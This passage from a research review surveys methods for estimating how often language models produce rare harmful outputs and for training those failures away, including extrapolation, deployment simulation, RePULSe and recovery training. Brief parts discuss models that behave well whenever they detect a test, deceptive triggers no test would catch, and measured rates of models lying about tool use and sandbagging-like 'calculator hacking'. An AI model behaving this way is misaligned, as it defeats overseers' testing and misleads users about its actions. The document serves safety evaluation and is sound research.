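Liu, Didier and colleagues also use only text from the original model. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group similar ones, then copy responses in small groups and remove some from crowded ones. This step doesn't change a group's total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. For a toxic story with a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, the average of 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference value when the groups were initially based on the model's internal activations. Individual runs varied by more than the value itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as counting.

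This approach's samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes. When the researchers lowered the threshold for toxicity, reused samples from two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals had concentrated on responses that met the old definition. Estimates from their own method's reused samples were off by no more than 15%.

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from a modified model that fails more often. They take two saved versions of a model, from before and after fine-tuning that made a failure rarer. Starting from the later version, they push each token's probabilities in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until failures become common. On their tasks, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in roughly a straight line with the size of the push, so they measure the rate at one push size and extend the line back to zero. They calculate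 the line's slope from how quickly the probabilities of the observed failures change with the push. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a similar extrapolation from a less safe variant of Qwen 3 4B.

With 1,024 judged responses per measurement, 37 of 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for probabilities down to a few in 100,000. In the case where importance sampling gave estimates 63 and 77 times too low, extrapolation was only 31% too high. But one extrapolated estimate was about eight times too low. Extrapolation gives a rate for both versions of the model, so developers could use it to measure how much a reinforcement learning stage reduced a rare failure. It would not work for a failure that the training left unchanged, because reversing the training would not make that failure more common.

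The lowest independently checked probabilities come from Yang and colleagues, who retrain the model's weights to create a proposal. They penalize it for moving too far from the original so that it doesn't concentrate on a few easy ways to fail. They mainly tested whether a chosen token appears anywhere in a response. The model assigns that token a probability at every position, so ordinary samples give a precise reference value even if the token never appears. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. With training included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting for probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. However, a single token appearing is a much simpler event than a harmful answer, and the training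 needs a signal that points toward the failure.

### Cost, access and validation

| Method | Cost for one prompt | Access needed | Lowest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | 500 to 1,000 samples, plus a shared search for settings | Model weights and examples of the behavior | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tilted Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | About 8 million samples | Responses and a graded score | No independent values for the far tail |
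| Extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | 1,024 judged samples, plus unjudged ones | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 |
| Retraining (Yang and colleagues) | A training run, then as few as 128 samples | Model weights and a training signal | 1 in a billion, for single tokens |

Steering takes much less computing than the Markov chain to answer a single yes-or-no question. The chain's samples show the whole range of scores, though, and Dorman and colleagues estimate that their analysis would take about one second of the computing that Google uses to run its Gemini models. Because the chain needs only generated text, outside researchers could run it on a commercial model without seeing its weights, as long as the company lets them continue a partly written response. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only that ability and the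 model's token probabilities.

Neither method has been verified on rare, harmful responses, the failures that matter most. Angell and colleagues studied realistic harmful requests but could check only fairly common failures. Dorman and colleagues studied a much rarer property, but in a model that writes children's stories.

### Long reasoning and conversations

Angell and colleagues show that their formula still works for reasoning models if the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer, even when the judge reads only the answer. But the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the weights could then vary enormously. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a change of one standard deviation in the total changes the weight by a factor of about 2 over 200 tokens and about 150 over 10,000 tokens.

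Switching back to the original model early would keep the importance weights manageable, but this works only if a few altered tokens can make a harmful answer likely. That may be possible in models where refusal is nearly determined by the time the reasoning starts. In models that lose their tendency to refuse at the end of the reasoning, the alteration would have to come later.

In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's replies. A simulated user writes the other messages, and its probabilities cancel out if the same simulation talks to both models. The estimate is then only as realistic as the simulation. The probabilities of an agent's tool outputs also cancel out if the tools respond the same way to the same actions. Methods that restart from partway through a response are harder to use with agents, because they must also restore every file, message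 and account to its state at that moment. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or conversations because of the computation required.

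## How can rare failures be forecast across many prompts?

Knowing how likely a model is to fail on one prompt isn't enough to predict how often it will fail in use. A developer might test 1,000 prompts and then release the model to users who send a billion. The most dangerous of those billion are probably not among the 1,000, so the developer has to predict their elicitation probabilities from those of the tested prompts.

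Sampling one response per test prompt reveals little about small elicitation probabilities. Estimating the probabilities themselves provides much more information. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, and in February 2025 they published a method that extrapolates this trend to far more prompts than a developer can test.

### Three measures of risk

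The method forecasts three quantities for a set of n prompts:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the prompt most likely to cause a failure and reuse it. Aggregate risk matters more for ordinary traffic, and it can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit the behavior. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

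### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that worst-query risk follows a power law:

−ln(p of the worst of n prompts) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The quantity −ln p is large when p is tiny and falls to zero as p approaches 1. Suppose it is 20 for the worst of 100 test prompts and 10 for the worst of 1,000. It has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts, so the power law predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase:

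| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |

If all rarer prompts follow the same law, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 35%, and about one prompt in 7 million has an elicitation probability above 50%. A developer who drew a single response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing a failure.

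In practice, two points are too few to fit a trend. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). This turns the power law into a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores, because typical prompts may follow a different pattern from extreme ones.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail produces the straight line. They motivate this choice by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls during training. They don't prove it, so its support comes from how well the forecasts work.

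The power law also implies that, with enough prompts, some prompt will elicit the behavior almost every time. If no prompt could raise the probability of a particular behavior above 1%, a forecast across enough prompts would be too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each request. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts.

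| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Behavior frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved with more prompts, and its forecasts of behavior frequency got worse, probably because the extra prompts were mostly typical ones.

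The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimates were larger for longer forecasts, which would happen if the true probabilities stopped rising.

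They also tested whether instructions for ordinary applications could lead a model to make bad choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. When no test instruction had raised the probability of the bad answer above 50%, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, against 18 for the baseline. The method's advantage was small for worst-query risk but remained large for behavior frequency.

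### Proxies for harm

Most of these figures measure one of two proxies for the probability of a response that a person would judge harmful. Jones and colleagues used proxies because estimating that probability directly for thousands of prompts would have taken an enormous number of samples.

For worst-query and aggregate risk, they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the harmful information. This takes a single run of the model but leaves out all other wordings of the same information. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to the case where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

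A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured harm more directly. The researchers drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the responses that contained the key word anywhere. Worst-query forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the risk would exceed 50%. Even this proxy is imperfect, because a refusal that mentioned the key word would count as a failure.

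### When the prompts change

The forecasts also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues divided one large set of prompts at random. Real attackers change their prompts in response to what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The researchers did not test how accurate the forecasts remain under such changes.

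The assumption fails completely for a behavior with a specific trigger. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and no test prompt contains it, the ten highest scores contain no information about the trigger. The method suits behaviors whose probability rises gradually from the safest prompts to the most dangerous ones.

Angell and colleagues addressed the problem of proxies. Their importance sampling method estimates the chance that a judge would rate a response as harmful, so it can replace the fixed sentence. They already had estimates for 7,725 reworded harmful requests. They put 30% of these in a test set and used them to predict the worst-query risk for prompts drawn from the other 70%:

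P(worst of n prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less. For example, if 1% of test prompts exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. The predictions closely matched the results for the held-out prompts.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula does not extend any trend, so if no test prompt exceeds the threshold, it predicts that no later prompt will. The set of unseen prompts was also only a little more than twice as large as the test set. Each original request had 25 rewordings, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every request in both sets. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than for new kinds of request.

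### Random inputs to small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, October 2024) studies a version of the problem in which only the prompt is random. The model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt either produces a chosen target token or doesn't. The task is to estimate how often random prompts will produce it.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest of these appeared only about four times, so their reference probabilities are rough. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536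 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

They compared two approaches. One applies importance sampling to the inputs instead of the responses. It searches for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects for having favored them. The simpler version of this search treats each position in the input separately and favors tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other version changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

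The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, works even when none of the sampled inputs produces the target token. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records the activations just before the output and estimates how often more extreme values would occur. The better of its two versions splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, and checks which combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations without running the model again. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

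Importance sampling was the most accurate, with the position-by-position search doing better on the smaller models and the one-token-at-a-time search doing better on the larger ones. Splitting and recombining activations came second. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token, which is about as well as ordinary sampling could do at these probabilities.

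The methods are less usable than their scores suggest. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating an unknown risk would not have known probabilities to fit the formula to. Wu and Hilton also point out that a single forbidden token would be easy to filter out, whereas the failures that matter involve long responses or actions.

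### Estimating a failure without an example

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one. The center explains why in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Importance sampling can be no better than its search for examples of the failure, and that search may fail because the dangerous inputs are extremely rare or because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. A model that detects tests would occasionally mistake one for real use, so its probability of catastrophic behavior in testing would be slightly higher than a harmless model's, even if no practical number of tests ever caught a mistake.

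Such an estimate is sometimes possible, as with a *hash function*, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that the hash function SHA-256 turns into a particular string of 256 bits. But it scrambles inputs so thoroughly that treating its output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of getting that string, one in 2^256.

For a neural network, the center proposes estimating the probability of a rare failure from the network's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. We could measure each feature's frequency from ordinary samples. If the features are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure directly by sampling. A more general method starts with an approximate distribution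 of inputs and calculates how each layer of the network would transform it.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling. It then turned to simpler networks and the more modest goal of outperforming ordinary sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, whose layers are wide. The method passes an approximate distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the work includes a demonstration on low-probability events. However, these networks had random weights and no training, so the result does not show whether the method can handle the structure that training creates.

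A former researcher at the center has published several reasons to doubt that it can. One is that some correlations exist in the world but not in the model. Suppose a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, they coincide 2 times in 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. Studying the network more closely won't show whether the properties are independent or occur together.

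The critic also doubts that any method could account for all the ways a model might produce a rare response. A model given ten random words could drift into a threat by the end of a 100-word reply in countless ways, and if it can search the web, whether it does so also depends on what it finds there. A deliberately deceptive model could choose a signal for misbehaving that no test distribution is likely to produce, such as the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be astronomically small.

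According to the critic, the center responds that estimates need only reflect what the model has learned about these probabilities, a standard the critic considers too unclear to apply. The independence problem, at least, seems hard to avoid, since the product of many small probabilities is only as reliable as the assumption that they are independent. This line of work could still help compare models or guide training, where the estimate wouldn't need to match the true rate.

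### Simulating deployment

A developer with an existing product can use records of what people asked the previous model instead of guessing what they will ask the next one. OpenAI developed a method based on such records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

The study used ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, each cut off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses showing each kind became the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

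The table gives examples for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, which means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. That forecast was 21 times too low.

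The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

But the simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4 and showed no overall advantage in the planned statistical test. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, but a developer can't know before release which rates will do so.

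Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before looking at the observed rates. They later found they had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

To find the source of the errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations in the simulated environment. The largest errors came mainly from differences between that environment and the real product, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the result applies only to successive versions of one chatbot, and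 a new product could change the conversations much more.

Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests. Outside researchers can get some of this benefit by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

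All these behaviors are common by the standards of the earlier sections. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 1 in 310 responses to 1 in 45,000. A training run with a million relevant samples would probably include even the rarest behavior about 20 times. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer failures by simulating more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. This is importance sampling over prompts. A developer could also apply Jones and colleagues' method to recorded conversations, but would need an elicitation probability, not just a single response, for each conversation, or at least for the riskiest ones. Neither approach would anticipate a failure that depends on a new tool or ability if nothing in the old conversations triggers it.

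## Which training methods reach failures that ordinary sampling misses?

More on-policy training removes a rare failure slowly, because it directly corrects only the responses that the model produces. Other methods sample different responses, give bad responses more weight, start the model from a worse position, or train it on a fixed set of bad examples.

### A second model that samples bad responses

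In the two-token experiment, the method that kept reducing the probability of bad outputs was RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It trains a proposal model alongside the main one. As in importance sampling, the proposal's job is to fail often, but here its failures become training examples. Each training step works as follows:

1. The main model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and an ordinary REINFORCE update changes their probabilities according to their rewards.
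2. The proposal writes its own responses to the same prompts, and the reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm reweights the proposal's responses to approximate a target distribution that favors low rewards.
4. An extra loss lowers the main model's log-probability of those reweighted responses.
5. A separate update moves the proposal closer to the target.

The target is

target(x) ∝ P_main(x) × exp(−b × reward(x))

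which is a tilted distribution like the one Dorman and colleagues used for estimation, except that it favors low scores. It depends on the current main model, so once training has suppressed one kind of bad response, the target shifts toward the kinds that are still relatively likely. In limited tests, a target based on the original model did worse.

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with a loss that penalizes it for giving too little probability to anything the target would produce. They do this because the extra loss cannot correct a kind of failure that the proposal never produces, and a proposal trained only to earn low rewards might produce only one type of insult.

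### Why the decline can become exponential

Under ordinary training, the bad response in the two-response model declines as 1/t, because the push on its logit is proportional to its own probability p. Suppose instead that a sampler supplies the bad response at every step, and that a loss of strength c lowers its log-probability. The bad response's logit then falls at the rate c(1 − p) and the good response's logit rises at the same rate, which gives

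dp/dt = −2c × p(1 − p)²

For small p, the solution is close to

p = p₀ × e^(−2ct)

Ordinary training has p² where this equation has p. The missing factor was the chance that the model would produce the bad response, which no longer matters. Each hundredfold reduction now takes the same time:

| Fall in the bad response's probability | Ordinary training | Extra loss alone, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
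| 1% to 0.01% | 4,950 | about 230 |
| 0.01% to 0.0001% | 495,000 | about 230 |
| 0.0001% to 0.000001% | 49,500,000 | about 230 |

RePULSe's actual target stops supplying the bad response at a constant rate once that response becomes rare enough. If the two rewards differ by 1, a draw from the target is bad with probability p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−b)). Nearly every draw is bad while p is far above e^(−b), which is about 1 in 22,000 for b = 10. When p is far below that level, most draws are good and the share of bad ones is again proportional to p. The decline then returns to 1/t, although with c = 0.01 it is still about 220 times as fast as under ordinary training.

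A target that includes only responses below a reward threshold would avoid this limit in the two-response model. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried one and found that it worked worse, possibly because the proposal learns nothing when none of its samples falls below the threshold, which is the original sampling problem again.

### RePULSe on larger models

Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with responses of up to 100. They trained both models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. A SmolLM response counted as bad if its reward was below −5, on a range of about −7 to 7. For Llama, the cutoff was −7, and rewards usually ranged from about −10 to 10. They chose these cutoffs after reading samples, so that most responses below them would be plainly bad.

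The RePULSe paper trains each method under several settings and compares the best combinations of average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, and frequency of bad responses. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than PPO, REINFORCE and versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, although for SmolLM the advantage appeared only at the lower frequencies of bad responses. It also did better than a version that drew its bad examples from the main model, so drawing them from a separate proposal mattered. Among the best settings, those with fewer bad responses still had lower average reward.

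The experiments don't show whether RePULSe reaches the one-in-a-million failures that the researchers give as their motivation. They tested each trained Llama model on 10,000 responses, far too few to measure such a rare failure. RePULSe seemed to make an automated jailbreak attack less successful, but that test used only ten prompts.

Each RePULSe update needs two sets of samples and takes about twice as much computing as a standard update. In the main comparison, every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still did better, probably because training had nearly converged and further ordinary updates added little. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge. Two passes over the prompts with RePULSe could then beat two passes with the standard methods, but did much worse than four passes with the standard methods.

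Zhao and colleagues doubt that the results will automatically carry over to larger models. A well-trained model starts with so few bad responses that the proposal may have little to learn from, and there are more kinds of failure to find in longer responses. The method also produces a model trained to be harmful, which could do damage if someone leaked or stole it.

RePULSe addresses unlikely responses to prompts the developer already has and does not search for new situations. Its proposal model learns to produce only responses that the reward model scores badly.

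*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies a related idea to a single known failure, endless repetition, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features, to steer the model into repeating itself, then adds these responses to reinforcement learning as negative examples. In all three Qwen3 models, repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts fell much faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement learning, and general abilities remained competitive. This method takes less searching than RePULSe, but developers must already know about the failure and be able to induce it.

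### Giving sampled failures more weight

Developers can also keep the model's own samples and change how much each one counts. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, replaces the average reward with the average over the worst fraction α of responses. If 99.9% of responses earn a reward of 1 and 0.1% earn 0, the ordinary average is 0.999. The average over the worst 1% is 0.9, so the failures lower it a hundred times as much.

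As long as p is below α, CVaR in the two-response model is 1 − p/α, and exact gradient training gives

dp/dt = −(2/α) × p²(1 − p)²

With α at 1%, the bad response therefore declines 100 times as fast as under ordinary training, but still as 1/t.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) brought CVaR to reinforcement fine-tuning. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of that method with different values of α, mainly on Pythia-70M, a very small model. Training on the worst 10% of responses instead of the worst 90% raised the average safety score of the worst 20% from 5.57 to 8.48 and that of the worst 80% from 8.74 to 9.14. On a second task, writing positive movie reviews, the same change improved the worst 20% but lowered the average over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. Those scores varied so much between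 runs that the drop may be due to chance.

Liu, Wu and colleagues then trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. It nearly matched models trained separately for each value of α.

Even within the worst 10% of samples, a one-in-a-million failure makes up only one in 100,000. A developer could set α to one in a million, but then 999,999 of every million samples would contribute nothing. Zhao and colleagues identify this waste as a central problem for CVaR methods.

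*Focal weighting* gives more weight to groups with few successes. Plyusov and colleagues multiply every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct responses)^γ

With γ = 1, a group of eight with seven correct responses gets a weight of one-eighth, while a group with only one gets seven-eighths. This weighting slows the reinforcement of answers that are already common. With groups of eight, it raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Ordinary GRPO needed groups of 32, four times as many samples, to reach about the same share. The KL penalty described earlier did slightly better.

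Focal weighting would backfire if a developer applied it unchanged to safety. A rare failure nearly always appears in a group where the other responses are acceptable, and the formula gives such groups little weight. In a group of eight with one failure, it would shrink the failure's advantage from −2.65 to −0.33.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) adjust rewards within a group instead. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs it sampled, so they reduced the reward for the more common ones by up to 25%. In one pass over 9,600 theorems, the model solved 8,023, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. Part of the gain may come from a stronger KL penalty introduced at the same time. Common and rare incorrect proofs both still earn zero, so the method does nothing about rare failures.

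None of these methods can directly correct a failure that never appears in a sample, because a weight only changes the effect of samples that were drawn. For example, suppose a failure has a probability of one in 100 million and carries a penalty large enough to make up for its rarity. In a run of one million samples, there is a 99% chance that the penalty never applies. In the other 1% of runs, it applies in one enormous update that could damage the model. GRPO would cancel the penalty's extra size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

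Larger groups include more failures, but finding a one-in-a-million failure would still take millions of responses to a single prompt. Reweighting is therefore most useful for failures that training occasionally samples. It can affect rarer ones only if the correction generalizes.

### Training on prompts that cause failures

Changing the prompt can raise the rate at which a failure is sampled far more than changing the weights can. The paraphrase tests showed that a single rewording can make a failure that training would almost never sample appear in nearly every group. *Red-teaming* means searching for such prompts, and *adversarial training* means training the model on what the search finds.

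*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the use of red-teaming examples in training developed. Early work added them to the data for supervised fine-tuning. Later work used them in reinforcement learning, either to train the reward model or to update the policy. The paper also proposes a more efficient way to find varied harmful responses to a single fixed prompt, which could supply training examples without massive sampling.

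Adversarial training is the most direct remedy for failures that depend on an unusual prompt. But the model may still give a one-in-a-million bad response to an ordinary prompt unless the correction generalizes far enough. Zhao and colleagues regard their method as complementary to adversarial training, because they can use its proposal distribution to search for unlikely bad responses to the prompts that red-teaming finds.

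### Training to recover from a bad start

Recovery training starts the model partway through a bad response. This trains it in states that it would almost never reach by itself and that shallow alignment does not cover.

Qi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. To preserve its other abilities, they also trained it to repeat its original answers to harmless instructions.

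The table shows the share of harmful outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat in several tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Automated attack on the prompt, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |

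The results for decoding settings matter most for rare responses, because any harmful openings in those tests came from the model's own sampling. The model avoided such openings or recovered from them more often than before. In a general test of helpfulness, its answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

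Young proposes a recovery penalty for the training objective. It applies after harmful openings drawn from a chosen collection, and it is larger when the model gives less probability to tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". At position t, the penalty has strength μ × γ^(t−1), where γ is at most 1. Past the point where the harm is settled, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a recovery token by

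exp(μ × γ^(t−1))

With μ = 5 and γ = 1, a recovery probability of 1% rises to 60%. With γ = 0.98, it rises to only about 6% at the 50th token, so the protection weakens later in the response. Keeping γ at 1 avoids this, but the model then moves further from its starting point with every additional token, which may harm its other abilities. If the original recovery probability is one in a million, μ has to be about 14 to raise it to 50%.

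Young gives a mathematical argument for this objective but no experimental results. A recovery token doesn't guarantee a recovery, since a model can apologize and then continue with the harmful answer. Progress toward the ideal solution could also be slow, because the gradient of the penalty contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the recovery probability. Imitating a refusal, as in the method of Qi and colleagues, gives a factor of 1 − p, which is a hundred times as large when p = 1%.

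### Recovery through reinforcement learning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Its method, RECAP, starts some training responses with flawed reasoning written by another model, which leans toward complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The trained model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. The update applies only to the tokens that the trained model wrote, so the model never learns to imitate the flawed reasoning.

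This is still on-policy training, but it starts from a different state. It works only if the model sometimes recovers, because otherwise every response in the group earns the same low reward. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model recovered often enough, answering safely 45% of the time when given unsafe reasoning in a test.

The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts:

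| Test | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, ordinary | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Same requests, after unsafe reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers to jailbreak prompts | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness score on harmless requests | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

The first two rows show that ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen model as safe as RECAP did on plain requests, but left it much less safe than RECAP did once its reasoning had gone wrong. A standard safety test can therefore miss the difference between these methods. There were also gains on jailbreak prompts, even though those tests included no flawed reasoning.

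RECAP did not make the models refuse more harmless requests, probably because it also trained them to recover from excessive caution. Mathematics scores held steady, and total response length was similar. The main extra work is preparing the flawed reasoning, but Peng and colleagues found that reasoning from a different family of models worked about as well, so developers may be able to reuse it.

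Adding flawed reasoning to half of the prompts gave the best balance. Adding it to every safety prompt made the model less safe than adding it to an intermediate share, apparently because the model got no practice at starting its own reasoning safely. Giving the model good reasoning to start from worked worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

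Recovery training addresses rare states within a response, and it can make the whole behavior rarer even if a bad opening stays just as likely. But these tests don't measure very low probabilities. The 99.7% in the first row corresponds to about one unsafe answer in 313.

### Does adversarial training fix only what the search finds?

Young objects that adversarial training addresses only attacks that it has seen. Lyu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this question. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and then inserted harmful text of 25 to 100 tokens, either at the start of a response or partway through a refusal:

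| Fine-tuning | Harmful output, text at the start | Harmful output, text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 7–21% | 3–6% |

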